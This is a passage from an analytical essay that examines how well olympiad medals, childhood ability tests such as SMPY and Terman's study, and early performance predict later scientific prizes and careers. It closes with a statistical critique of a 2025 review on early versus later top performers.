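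| Medal | Multiple of the universities' rate | Approximate rate implied |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold | 70.9 | 1 in 60 |
| IMO silver | 25.0 | 1 in 165 |
| IOI gold | 18.2 | 1 in 230 |
| IMO bronze | 10.1 | 1 in 410 |
| IOI bronze | 7.2 | 1 in 580 |
| IOI silver | 5.3 | 1 in 780 |

"Bronze" in the text is almost certainly a mistake for "gold." Even with that correction, there are two different rates for IOI gold, 1 in 147 and 1 in 230. They may differ because the chart covers people who competed up to 2003, while the regression seems to include much younger medalists. Including them would lower the rate more for informatics than for mathematics, because the informatics contest began thirty years later and a larger share of its medalists are recent.

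Agarwal and colleagues searched thesis databases, university websites and LinkedIn for the top 100 scorers at each of five olympiads in 2000. They found doctorates for 58% of the 500, compared with about 1% of Americans and less than 0.2% of people worldwide. The share was 64% for scorers from high-income countries and 53% for those from low- and lower-middle-income countries, a smaller gap than among IMO participants.

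These rates are approximate. Anyone the search missed counts as having no doctorate, which lowers the rates. The JD, an American law degree, counts as a doctorate even though it involves little research training. Still, the gap between mathematics and informatics is 19 percentage points, which is too large to attribute to chance with 100 people in each group.

The contests' different sizes may explain some of that gap. At their 2026 sizes, the top 100 would be the best 15% at the IMO but the best 27% at the IOI, so the informatics group is probably less selective. Software jobs that don't require a doctorate are another likely reason, and medicine may have a similar effect in biology, though Agarwal and colleagues don't explain the lower rate for either contest.

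### Hit rate and coverage

One IMO gold medalist in 56 (1.8%) won a major prize. The newer version puts the figure at 3%. A foundation that gave scholarships to 100 gold medalists could therefore expect two or three of them to win such a prize, but it couldn't know in advance which ones.

The regression implies that about 0.27% of medalists of every color in all five olympiads, or one in 370, won a major prize. The rate could not have exceeded 8%, because there were only 1,744 prizewinners for 21,243 medalists. The count also covers only about thirteen years of awards, so a medalist who wins a first major prize in 2030 is counted as a non-winner. The chance of winning one over a whole career must therefore be higher, perhaps several times higher for the youngest groups.

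Coverage is also low, since olympiad participants won only 107 of the 2,124 awards, or 5%. In mathematics, IMO participants won 12.6%. The figures imply that about 600 of the awards were in mathematics, so olympiad participants won at most about 30 of the other 1,500, or 2%.

Medalists make up an even smaller share of prize winners than of prizes awarded. The regression implies that just under 60 medalists won at least one prize, about 3% of the 1,744 winners. A small group of former contestants seems to have won several prizes each.

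Much of the low coverage, however, is due to how recently the olympiads began and grew. Someone who won a prize in 2010 at the age of 65 left school in the early 1960s, when the IMO was a small contest for a handful of countries and no other science olympiad existed. As late as 1985, all the olympiads together had about 345 participants from 38 countries. They had 1,000 by 1996 and 1,800 by 2022. Nobody born before about 1969 could have competed in informatics or biology.

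If only 40% of the mathematics prizewinners had been at school in a country that sent an IMO team, and IMO participants won 12.6% of all the prizes, then they won about 31% of the prizes that went to people who could have competed. The true proportion is unknown, but the Fields Medal provides some evidence. Nearly all its recent winners were at school when the IMO was already large, and about half of those from 1994 to 2018 had IMO medals. That share is probably higher than among prizewinners in general, because the Fields Medal has an age limit. Among prizewinning mathematicians now in their thirties, the share who competed in the IMO is likely to be well above 13% but below half.

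Age explains less about the other sciences. Even if age masked four-fifths of the effect in those fields, true coverage would be at most about 10%.

Coverage is also low because some students never entered, and time alone won't change that. Agarwal and colleagues point out that contests barely reach parts of Africa and that entry fees keep some students out elsewhere. Few girls reach the IMO. Some very able teenagers dislike competing, or would rather spend hundreds of hours on something other than practice problems.

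Agarwal and colleagues argue that olympiads suit programs that cost thousands of dollars per student, such as a summer at a leading research university. It makes sense for these programs to choose students with much better odds than average, and missing most future scientists matters less because the programs could never have taken them all. This justifies using medals to fill a small number of places, but not making medals the main way into a field, which would have excluded most of the people who later won these prizes.

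### The thin evidence on informatics

IOI alumni won ten prizes in total, so the rates for IOI medals depend on a handful of people. The IOI gave 34 gold medals in 2024. If it had given that many every year from 1989 to 2022, the regression's rate of one in 230 would still mean only about five prizewinners. The chart's rate, applied to gold medals up to 2003, would mean three or four. One winner more or fewer would change the estimate by a fifth or more. IOI gold medalists probably win prizes more often than typical graduates of top universities, but there are too few winners to conclude that informatics predicts prizes a quarter as well as mathematics does.

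Prizes are also a poor measure of success in computing. In *The “Missing Nobels”*, Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule screened about 2,700 scientific prizes, ranked the 99 most prestigious and compared the number of winners in each field with the number of academics at leading American universities. Computer science had about 1.4 prizewinners a year for every thousand academics, roughly a quarter of the rate in physics. None of the 99 prizes was specifically for artificial intelligence. An IOI medalist who becomes an outstanding computer scientist therefore has fewer chances to appear in the data than an equally good physicist.

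IOI medalists won prizes at about 11 times the universities' rate, and IMO medalists at about 31 times. If computer scientists won prizes as often as physicists do, and IOI medalists won a proportional share of the additional prizes, this gap could disappear. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different lists of prizes and some IOI medalists work in other fields. It shows only that the bias could be large enough to explain the whole gap.

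The draft's choice of awards, however, helps IOI alumni. According to its appendix, the list for computer science and biology contains only early- and mid-career awards, because those olympiads are so young. The oldest IOI alumni were in their early fifties in 2022, so they would have had little chance of winning awards that usually go to people near the end of their careers.

Much of the best work in computing also takes place in companies, where people rarely compete for academic prizes. Agarwal and colleagues cite Vitalik Buterin, an IOI bronze medalist who created Ethereum, a platform for digital currency and contracts, and Guido van Rossum, an IMO bronze medalist who created the Python programming language. Both are persuasive examples of what former contestants can do, but most of the prizes on the list do not reward this kind of work.

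Direct evidence on careers would avoid these problems, but there is very little of it. There seems to be no study of informatics medalists' careers like Yuret's study of IMO medalists. Deedy Das's search for 18,000 medalists included informatics, but the reported shares of medalists in each career combine three olympiads. The best-known claim about programming contests, that their winners did worse as Google employees, is about job performance, not research.

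Most of the other research on programming contests is about the contests themselves. In *Trends on Returning Contestants and Geography at the International Olympiad in Informatics*, Lee, Reizin and colleagues (2024) analyzed IOI results from 2011 to 2023, especially those of students who competed in more than one year. Their analysis can help a coach choose a team, but it doesn't cover contestants' adult lives.

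Studies of university contests also leave open whether contest skill helps with research. The largest such contest is the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which university teams advance through regional rounds to a world final. *Evaluating Performance Consistency in Competitive Programming* compares ICPC results with ratings on Codeforces, a website that holds frequent online contests. The ratings matched the order of teams at the world final more closely than any single earlier ICPC round did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.596. If there are no ties, this means the ratings put about 80% of pairs of teams in the right order. So skill at these contests is fairly stable, and online ratings measure it well.

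Florida International University's *Full Alumni Success* lists former ICPC contestants who went to IBM, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Google and Meta, mostly as software engineers. The university made the list to promote its contest program, so it is unlikely to include alumni with disappointing careers. The list fits the idea that programming contests lead mainly to industry, but it can't be used to estimate what share of contestants succeed.

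A proper study would not be especially hard. The IOI publishes every contestant's score, and free indexes cover most computer science papers. Someone could match the two, as Agarwal and Gaule did for the IMO, to find out how many contestants published, whether higher scorers did better, and how many went into machine learning. Until then, anyone who recruits IOI medalists as future researchers is relying mainly on a doctorate rate from one year's contest and on ten prizes.

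### Why mathematics stands out

Top scorers in the physics and chemistry olympiads were as likely to earn doctorates as those in mathematics, but they won far fewer prizes. Either the top mathematics scorers become better researchers on average, or the prizes favor them.

The prizes favor mathematicians to some extent. Well over a quarter of the awards on the draft's list were for mathematics, though mathematicians make up a much smaller share of the world's scientists. Mathematicians can also win while young, which matters because most olympiad alumni are still fairly young. The Fields Medal is the only early-career award in the top tier of the ranking by Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, and mathematics has more awards near the top of their separate early-career list than any other discipline.

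Physics olympiad participants won only nine prizes, even though physics had the most prizewinners per academic of any field, at about five per thousand. The olympiad's later start can't explain much of this low total, because it began in 1967, only eight years after the IMO. Late recognition could be part of the reason, since a physicist may wait decades for a major award.

The size of the entry pool is a simpler explanation, which Agarwal and colleagues raise. A mathematics contest needs only paper and pencils, and many countries have held one for decades. The United States chooses its team of six from some 300,000 first-round entrants, or one in 50,000. If skill followed a bell curve, those six would be at least 4.1 standard deviations above the average entrant. In an imaginary contest with 4,000 entrants for four places, the team members would be at least 3.1 standard deviations above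 average. The IMO team would then be stronger even if the IMO's problems were no better at measuring ability. This assumes that both contests attract similar students, but a small contest might attract only the very keen.

The olympiads also differ in how selective their medals are. About two-thirds of chemistry contestants and 60% of biology contestants win medals, compared with about half in mathematics, physics and informatics. Gold goes to 12% of contestants in chemistry and 8% in physics. A chemistry medal is therefore slightly weaker evidence of ability, but the difference is much too small to explain one prize against 88.

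Mathematics problems may also test something closer to research, because IMO contestants must find proofs that nobody has taught them. In biology, the theory exams have about 100 questions on subjects such as cell biology, plant anatomy and genetics, and students learn six to twelve months ahead which areas the practical exams will cover, so knowledge and careful preparation count for more. The finding that scores on the hardest IMO problems best predict later careers supports this explanation. Informatics fits it less well, because IOI tasks also demand long and original thought, yet the contest's alumni have won few prizes.

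Agarwal and colleagues also consider whether success in other sciences depends more on laboratories, money and luck. They reject this explanation because IMO alumni also win prizes outside mathematics. But alumni won only 11 such prizes, less than 1% of those awarded in other fields, which is too few to rule the explanation out. A biologist's career can depend on whether an experiment works or a supervisor has funding, and an olympiad taken at seventeen can't measure either.

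The prize list and the size of the entry pool probably explain a good part of the mathematics advantage, but prize counts can't separate their effects from that of problem quality. A better test would compare the papers and citations of each olympiad's medalists with those of other researchers of the same age in the same field. If informatics medalists outperformed other young computer scientists by as much as IMO medalists outperform other young mathematicians, the prize list would be the most likely reason for the difference between the two contests.

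## Ability tests in childhood and the scientists they miss

A talent search can find able students who never took up contests, because a child only has to take one test. Julian Stanley's search at Johns Hopkins grew into the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 people into adulthood. The study provides much of the evidence on how well a test score at twelve predicts a scientific career.

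### Selecting children with a college entrance exam

Children usually entered the study by scoring in the top 3% on an ordinary achievement test at school and then taking the SAT. Lubinski and Benbow, who direct the study, explain in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (2006) that few of these children had formally studied algebra, so they had to work out for themselves problems that older students had practiced in class. The two psychologists therefore regard the SAT as more of a reasoning test at twelve than at seventeen. The children's scores varied as much as those of high-school students, and a few were above the admission cutoffs of elite universities.

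People in the top 1% differ widely in ability. On an IQ scale, the group runs from about 137 to over 200, more than a third of the whole range, although very few people score near the upper end.

| Cohort | People | Years identified | Age | Entry requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,188 | 1972–1974 | 12–13 | 390 in math or 370 in verbal (top 1 in 100) |
| 2 | 778 | 1976–1979 | 12 | 500 in math or 430 in verbal (top 1 in 200) |
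| 3 | 501 | 1980–1983 | 12 | 700 in math or 630 in verbal (top 1 in 10,000) |
| 4 | 1,130 | 1992–1997 | 12–14 | School achievement score in the top 3% |
| 5 | 714 | 1992 | 23–25 | First or second year of a leading US graduate program in science, math or engineering |

The first cohort came mainly from Maryland and the third from the whole country. The fifth, made up of graduate students, is a comparison group because its members had already entered the kind of program that talent searches are meant to predict. The researchers planned to survey the children at 18, 23, 33, 50 and 65. *Composing Meaningful Lives* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2023) reports on 334 of the highest scorers and 525 of the graduate students at age 50.

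### Whether higher scores still matter within the top 1%

Some psychologists have argued that ability stops mattering above a certain threshold. Seventy-nine academics argued in a 2005 letter in *Science* that there was little evidence linking the very highest test scores to more successful scientific careers. Researchers can test this with data from SMPY, because its cohorts differ so much in their scores.

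| Cohort | Men with any doctorate | Men with a doctorate in math, engineering, computing or physical science | Women with any doctorate | Women with a doctorate in those fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2% | 5.6% | 20.7% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 31.1% | 13.1% | 31.9% | 2.1% |
| 3 (math score of 700 or more) | 50.0% | 28.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% |

*Doctorates by age 33. The last row includes only 24 women.*

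The "any doctorate" figures include medical and law degrees, which account for about 18 of the 26 percentage points among men in the first cohort. The usual claim that a quarter to a half of these children earn doctorates therefore makes it seem that more of them become researchers than do. But the share earning scientific doctorates rises even more steeply with ability than the share earning any doctorate, increasing about fivefold among men between the first cohort and the third.

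The cohorts also grew up in different years and places, which could explain part of the increase. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow avoided this problem in 2005 by comparing high and low scorers within each of the first two cohorts, which totaled 1,975 people. The bottom quarter had averaged 455 on the math test and the top quarter 620. Twenty years later, the top quarter held significantly more scientific doctorates, patents and tenured posts at the fifty leading US universities. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) describe a similar comparison of more than 2,300 people by their combined math and verbal scores, with outcomes collected over 25 years after the test. The top quarter again had more doctorates and patents, and also more published papers.

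Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population, in which fewer than 2% of people earn a doctorate and about 1% hold a patent. Higher scores go with more achievement all the way up, so there is no sign of a threshold in these data. Still, most people in the top quarter don't become scientists.

### The top 1 in 10,000

The third cohort has received the most attention and is the only one that researchers have tried to replicate at the same level of ability. Duke University's Talent Identification Program ran its own searches. Makel and colleagues (2016), in *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, identified 259 of its participants who had scored as highly as SMPY's third cohort and looked up their achievements by about age 40.

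| Outcome | Duke (259 people) | SMPY (320 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 37% | 44% |
| Tenure at any college or university | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 39% | 24% |
| At least one patent | 9% | 15% |
| At least one National Science Foundation grant | 4% | 6% |

The broad result holds up well. Both groups earned doctorates at around twenty times the general rate, and the differences in doctorates and tenure are small enough to be mostly chance. The gap in publications is too large to be mostly chance, and it runs in the opposite direction. Medical Xpress' *Researchers confirm link between high test scores in adolescence and adult accomplishments* (2016) mentions that the Duke figures came from web searches, which would miss a patent or a paper under a changed name. The sample is new, but the team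 is not wholly independent, because SMPY's directors were among the paper's five authors.

A few people account for much of the group's achievement, so its average is a poor guide to what a typical member did. According to Vanderbilt University's *Who Rises to the Top?*, the 320 SMPY members had produced 392 scientific papers by age 38, but three-quarters of the members had published nothing peer-reviewed in any field. Seven people had won more than three-quarters of the group's grant money. The mathematician Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal at 31, also tested at this level.

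In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006) compared 380 people from the third cohort with 586 of the graduate students when both groups were in their mid-thirties. Similar shares of each group had tenure-track posts at the top fifty universities, although the first group had qualified with one test score before age 13. The researchers concluded that the two groups were about equally successful, with the group identified in childhood arguably ahead.

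That conclusion depends on what counts as success. The paper counted anyone with a medical degree, an income of at least $100,000 or a post at a top-fifty university, and 43% of the people tested as children qualified, compared with 30% of the graduate students. This measure includes surgeons and corporate lawyers but can exclude a physicist at a lower-ranked university. The graduate students did better on measures closer to research: 27% had patents, compared with 14.5% of those tested as children, and 69% worked as scientists, engineers or university teachers, compared with 46%. Admission to a leading graduate program is therefore more useful for identifying researchers, although it comes a decade later.

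### Mathematical, verbal and spatial strengths

Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) followed 2,409 people from the top 1% in ability for more than 25 years. Their total scores helped predict whether they produced notable creative work, and the difference between their math and verbal scores predicted what kind. People who were relatively stronger in math were more likely to earn patents and hold scientific posts, while those who were relatively stronger verbally were more likely to write novels and hold posts in the humanities.

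The same thing happens among the most able children. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), in *Top 1 in 10,000*, divided 320 people into those whose math score was far above their verbal score, those with the opposite pattern and those with balanced scores. By age 23, 69% of the 185 people in the math group had taken or planned a first degree in mathematics, engineering, computing or physical science, compared with 29% of the 73 in the verbal group. All of them could have handled almost any course of study, so they presumably chose what they did best or liked most.

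Talent searches based on the SAT don't measure spatial ability, the capacity to picture and rotate objects in the mind. In the late 1970s, 563 participants took separate spatial tests. By age 48, 160 of them had published or patented something. Their math and verbal scores at thirteen explained 10.5% of the variation in which kind of work they had produced, and adding the spatial score raised this to 18%. Lubinski and Benbow (2006) estimate that talent searches miss about half of the top 1% in spatial ability, a group that probably includes many future engineers and inventors.

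### What the follow-ups cannot separate

SMPY's results look most impressive when compared with the general population, but that comparison makes them look better than they should, because many of these children came from families that would have steered them toward a doctorate whatever they scored. SMPY has no comparison group of children with similar parents and schools but ordinary scores. Family background also seems to matter within the group. About 30% of the top scorers in the 2006 comparison had a parent born abroad, compared with 41% of the most successful among them.

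Schooling is another difficulty. Of the 320 people in the 2001 study, 95% had accelerated in some way, moving through school material faster than usual. About half had skipped a grade, and 57% had taken college courses while in high school. Two 25-year studies of SMPY participants found that those who had accelerated more later produced more creative work than equally able people who had accelerated less. Acceleration may well have helped, but ambitious students and determined parents are the ones who ask for it, so the comparison can't show how much of the later success it caused.

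The children also knew that they had done well. High scorers were invited to summer programs where they could cover a full high-school course in three weeks with children like themselves. That could change a great deal for a twelve-year-old who is bored at school. A regression discontinuity at the cutoff for invitations would help measure the effect of an invitation. *Do Schools Matter for High Math Achievement?* (Ellison and Swanson, 2015) cites three such studies of American elite schools and gifted programs, all of which found that admission did not improve the test scores of students who only just got in. Those studies offer little evidence about careers, or about students far above the cutoff.

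Comparisons within the top 1% are safer on this point because every participant knew they had been selected. They aren't completely safe, since the highest scorers could also get faster classes and more attention. SMPY is also weak evidence about how an equally able child would do with no further support after the test.

### The laureates Terman turned away

The best-known failure of childhood testing came half a century before SMPY. In the early 1920s, the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began a study to follow gifted children through life. He used an IQ test with a cutoff at about the top 1%, and eventually enrolled 1,528 people. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez took the test as boys and scored below the cutoff.

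Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Alvarez won it in 1968. No one whom Terman had accepted ever won a Nobel Prize, as Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* points out. This was even though Terman got some of them into Stanford, anonymously arranged scholarships and recommended them for jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

One explanation is that Terman used the wrong test. It relied heavily on verbal ability, and Lubinski and Benbow think a test of mathematical reasoning would "undoubtedly" have found both boys. That is plausible for two future physicists, but no childhood math scores are available to check it.

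Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, offer a more general explanation. They simulated Terman's selection from 168,000 candidates, allowing for the imperfect reliability of IQ scores and the relationship between IQ and winning a Nobel Prize. They found that Terman was unlikely to select future laureates, mainly because laureates are so rare and the IQ cutoff was so high. Changing the procedure enough to catch one or both boys would have been impractical.

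An invented example shows how this can happen with a test that works very well. Suppose that IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose also that future laureates average 130 as children, with the same spread as everyone else. The proportion of laureates above a cutoff $c$ is then

$$P(\text{selected}\mid\text{laureate}) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-130}{15}\right)$$

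where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

| Children selected | Score needed | Coverage of future laureates | Chance of a prize, compared with the average child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 119 | 76% | 7.6 times |
| Top 1% | 135 | 37% | 37 times |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 156 | 4% | about 430 times |

As the cutoff rises, each selected child is more likely to become a laureate, but the group includes fewer of the future laureates. If future laureates have an average IQ of 130, a cutoff at the top 1% misses 63% of them. The chance of missing two out of two is then about 40%, so it would be unremarkable that Terman missed both. If their average were 122.5, the test would have more than a 50% chance of missing both. These two rejections therefore don't show that IQ is irrelevant to physics.

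Even a perfect test would not have helped Terman much. If both boys had entered the study, only about 1 in 760 of its participants would have won a Nobel Prize.

Luck on the day makes a high cutoff even less accurate. Ellison and Swanson report that when students with a perfect 800 on the math SAT take it again, only 15% get another 800, and their average falls to 752. Some people just below a cutoff are as able as those just above it.

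SMPY shows what share of high scorers later earn doctorates, but it can't directly measure what share of doctorate holders were high scorers, because it follows only children who passed the test. If 44% of the top 1 in 10,000 scorers earn doctorates and 2% of the whole population does, this group earns roughly 0.2% of all doctorates, or one in 450.

### Who never takes the test

All this assumes that every child takes the test. In practice many don't, and the reasons often have little to do with ability.

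In the United States, selection for the IMO begins with the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The economists Ellison and Swanson studied the 2007 test for older students, which has 25 multiple-choice questions. Only about 3,000 schools gave it, roughly a tenth of American high schools. These tend to be strong schools, but the economists estimate that only about half of the country's high-achieving students could take the test at their own school.

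Ellison and Swanson then asked whether similar schools that gave the paper did equally well. They took 1,984 ordinary public schools, leaving out those that select their students, and counted how many students in each scored at least 100 out of 150. That is about as hard as getting a perfect score on the math SAT. Their model for the expected number at school $i$ was

$$\lambda_i = e^{X_i\beta}\,u_i$$

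where $X_i$ describes the school and its neighborhood, including parents' education, income and ethnic makeup. The multiplier $u_i$ covers everything else and averages 1 across schools. A school with a multiplier of 2 has twice as many high scorers as its demographics would predict.

Ellison and Swanson estimate that 32% of schools had multipliers below 0.5, 11% had multipliers above 2 and about 1% had multipliers above 5. If only demographics mattered, every multiplier would be close to 1. Several of the most unexpectedly successful schools had a long-serving star teacher. Parents' education also mattered a lot. Each additional percentage point of adults with graduate degrees was associated with about 7% more high scorers.

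The differences between schools could have less interesting explanations, such as some schools pressing more of their good students to enter. To check this, Ellison and Swanson looked at scores of 120 or more, because hardly any students capable of scoring that high would skip the contest. The differences between schools were larger at that level. The variance of the multiplier was 2.18 for scores of 120, compared with 0.73 for scores of 100.

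Ellison and Swanson also counted perfect scores on the SAT and the ACT, a rival college entrance exam, which should reflect the mix of families at least as much as the teaching. The variance here was only 0.23, from which they calculate that unmeasured differences between families explain at most 32% of the variance at the lower contest level. That limit may be too low, because a parent with a mathematics doctorate probably does more for a child's contest score than for an SAT score, which many good students can reach without help. Still, there would have to be a great many such parents, concentrated in particular places, to explain all of the difference. Ellison and Swanson seem justified in concluding that many more students could have reached this level at a different school.

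Girls' scores depend even more on where they go to school. In AMC data from the late 2000s, the highest-scoring boys came from a variety of backgrounds, but about half of the highest-scoring girls came from just 20 schools. Unless those schools enrolled half of the country's most mathematically able girls, many equally able girls elsewhere never got the chance to develop the same skill.

The gender gap starts well before the IMO, where about 10% of participants are women. Boys outnumbered girls by more than ten to one among the very highest scorers on the AMC. THE Journal's *Gender Gap among Math High Achievers Evident by Grade 9* (2018) describes later research on the same contests, which found a clear gap by ninth grade that widened through high school.

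Part of the reason may be what able girls want to do. Women from SMPY's talent searches had more evenly matched math and verbal scores than the men, and broader interests. Lubinski and Benbow argue that society loses no talent when such women choose medicine or law, because it gains a good doctor or lawyer. That is fair, but three American studies of people in the top 1% of ability suggest that what people want depends partly on what is open to them.

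| Study | Men with doctorates | Women with doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| Terman, begun in 1920 | 27% | 4% |
| Project Talent, begun in 1960 | 30% | 5% |
| SMPY's first two cohorts, 1970s | 28% | 24% |

The men's rate hardly changed in half a century, while the women's rose sixfold. Women's ability can't have risen that much, so most of the increase must have come from changes in universities, employers and families. A researcher who had judged girls' potential from Terman's results would have badly underestimated it.

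Family income has a similar effect. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income. Early math scores predicted who would invent, but the income gap remained among children with similar scores. Ellison and Swanson, by contrast, found no more high scorers in richer areas after adjusting for education and other factors, but they studied only schools that gave the contest, which were mostly in well-off neighborhoods.

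The most eminent scientists also come disproportionately from well-off homes. Novosad, Asher and colleagues (2024) found in *Access to Opportunity in the Sciences* that the average Nobel laureate in the sciences grew up in a household between the 87th and 90th percentiles of socioeconomic status. Some of this could reflect abilities that successful parents pass on, but the inventors' results make it unlikely that ability explains everything. Access has become more equal since 1901, although it remains worse for women. Inequality between countries has barely fallen, which fits the finding that IMO participants from poor countries have weaker research records than participants from rich countries with the same scores.

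## Whether early stars and later leaders are different people

Olympiads and talent searches both miss most of the people who later win major prizes. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) go much further and argue that a program looking for future leaders shouldn't select the best young performers. If they are right, recruiting medalists is a mistake even for a funder who cares only about research talent.

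Their review appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It combines 19 datasets on 34,839 adults at the top of science, music, chess, sport and other professions, and makes three claims:

1. Early stars and later stars are about 90% different people.
2. Among the very best adults, those who reached the highest level had performed worse when young than those who finished just below them.
3. The very best adults had practiced their own discipline less when young, and other disciplines more, than the people just below them.

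Güllich and colleagues do not dispute the older studies of young people and of adults below the top level, which by their count cover more than a million participants. In those studies, better early performance and more practice generally go with better results later. They think the pattern changes at the very top. This surprised one of the four authors, the psychologist David Hambrick, who recalls his reaction as "This is crazy" in Scientific American's *Here’s how much practice you need to become the best*.

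### What "90% different" measures

The 90% figure comes from looking in both directions. In sport, 18% of the juniors who competed internationally went on to compete internationally as adults. Looking back, 28% of adult internationals had competed at that level as juniors. Güllich and colleagues combine the two shares as follows:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{P}{1+\frac{1-R}{R}\,P}$$

$P$ is the share of early stars who later succeed, and $R$ is the share of later stars who had been early stars. If $P$ is 18%, then 18 of 100 junior internationals reach the senior level. If $R$ is 28%, those 18 are part of a group of about 64 seniors, 46 of whom are new. Of the 146 people in the two groups combined, 12% belong to both and the other 88% are "different" people, meaning they belong to only one.

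This measure depends heavily on the sizes of the groups. Suppose every child in the top 1% on some test grew up to join the top 5% of earners. The test would have made no mistakes, but those children could fill only a fifth of the top earners' places, so the formula would put the difference between the groups at 80%.

The same limit affects the chess results. Güllich and colleagues followed 77 children who had ranked in the world's top ten for under-14s and traced the histories of 26 adults who had ranked in the world's top ten. Children leave the junior list when they turn 14, while adults can stay in the top ten for many years, so the junior list contains far more names. If both lists came from one generation and all 26 adults had been on the junior list, the groups would still be 66% different. An overlap of 10 people would make them 89% different, even though nearly 40% of the world's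 best adults would have come from a list of 77 children.

In the comparisons with earnings, a high headline percentage can obscure a strong association. Güllich and colleagues report that graduates of elite British schools, about 1% of the population, and the top 5% of earners are 92% different people. If the groups were exactly those sizes, about 44% of the schools' graduates would have become top earners, almost nine times the 5% rate for the whole population.

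Güllich and colleagues also report that the top 1% in childhood ability, based on data from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, and the top 5% of earners are 99% different. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would be just over 99% different, so this would mean that childhood ability hardly predicts high pay, which is hard to believe. The top earners' figures come from a US Census Bureau income table that contains no childhood test scores, so the researchers must have inferred how many of these earners had been in the top 1% as children.

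Even two groups of equal size have very different members when the cutoff is high. *Why the tails come apart* illustrates this with baseball. A pitch's speed as it leaves the hand closely predicts its speed over the plate, but the fastest pitches by one measure aren't the fastest by the other. If early and adult performance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9, which is far higher than anyone expects for human careers, the top 1% at each age are about 63% different people. With a correlation of 0.5, they are 93% different, but a child in the top 1% is 13 times as likely as the average child to be in the top 1% as an adult. "About 90% different" is therefore roughly what a fairly strong positive relationship would produce.

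Güllich and colleagues give a figure that makes the same point. Junior internationals have 49 times the odds of reaching senior internationals that other young athletes have. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) An invented population of 100,000 young athletes can match all their figures for sport at once:

| | Reached senior international level | Did not | Total |
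|---|---|---|---|
| Junior internationals | 171 | 779 | 950 |
| Other young athletes | 438 | 98,612 | 99,050 |
| All athletes | 609 | 99,391 | 100,000 |

Among these athletes, 18% of the junior internationals became senior internationals, about 41 times the rate of 0.44% among the others. But 72% of the senior internationals had never been junior internationals, and 88% of the athletes in either group were in only one of them. If junior and senior success were unrelated, only about six athletes would have been in both groups, instead of 171.

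So the first claim is accurate, but it isn't evidence against early selection. Sport and chess show the same pattern as olympiad medals, in which early stars are much more likely than others to reach the top but make up only a small share of those who do.

### The evidence on scientists

The second claim is the more serious challenge. If the greatest scientists started more slowly than the merely excellent ones, recruiters who rely on medals might choose the wrong people.

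The evidence on scientists starts well after the age of olympiad contestants. Güllich and colleagues use a study of 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry and 1,595 nominees who never won. It ranks them by citations over the 28 years before the award or nomination. The laureates ranked lower at first and later overtook the other nominees.

These were already working scientists, and the comparison doesn't match them by age. If laureates won at 50 and the other nominees were typically 60 when nominated, the graph would start by comparing 22-year-olds who had hardly published with 32-year-olds who had established careers. Güllich and colleagues don't give the two groups' ages, so it isn't clear how much this matters. They also used software to extract the data from a published graph, and their own version is a smoothed sketch in arbitrary units, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

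Another dataset compares 45 German Nobel laureates with 307 scientists who had won Germany's highest national science award but no Nobel Prize. The laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students and took longer to become full professors. Güllich and colleagues put the difference at 0.41 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen laureate would have started more slowly than a randomly chosen national award winner about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

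Neither measure is a good substitute for a test of teenage ability. A scholarship can depend on family income and on how many scholarships exist, and a professorship depends on when a position becomes vacant. The Second World War could also matter, because the data cover German scientists from 1945 to 2013. If the laureates were born earlier on average, more of them would have studied or looked for posts during or just after the war.

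The evidence on breadth has similar gaps. In the German data, the laureates had more experience of other scientific disciplines and of work outside science. In a larger comparison of 510 Nobel laureates with 2,900 members of the Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences, the laureates had more hobbies and other occupations outside science, with an average of two. But Nobel laureates attract biographers, so their hobbies are probably much better documented than those of ordinary academy members. Having a hobby also doesn't show that someone took it up early.

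The largest sample, 20,040 scientists with at least 20 papers each, comes from a study of "hot streaks," periods in which someone produces several of their most influential works close together. These streaks tended to follow a few years of work on varied subjects. The finding may interest established researchers, but it can't be used to select promising 17-year-olds.

Güllich and colleagues suggest three reasons why breadth might help. People who try several disciplines may be more likely to find the one that suits them, may learn how to learn, and may be less likely to burn out. All three are reasonable, and the first applies well to a contest student who has never tried research. But the datasets can't show that breadth was the cause. Someone who starts late and still reaches the top probably has some other advantage, such as unusual talent. Edson Filho, a sport psychologist at Boston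 University who was not involved in the review, told Scientific American that it leaves out money and coaching, which also affect who reaches the top.

### How selection can reverse a relationship

Many critics of the review argued that its second claim describes a selection effect, a pattern among chosen people that arises from how they were chosen. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of statistical fallacies*, the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes a post by the computer scientist Alex Dimakis that uses actors as an example. If looks and talent are unrelated, and an actor needs a lot of one or the other to succeed, then a successful actor who isn't good-looking must be talented. Looks and talent will therefore be negatively related among successful actors, a pattern statisticians call Berkson's paradox.

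Michel Nivard, another critic, argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the whole population. He calls the negative slope among elite performers "the mechanical consequence of selection," as quoted in *Selektions bias*, a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne.

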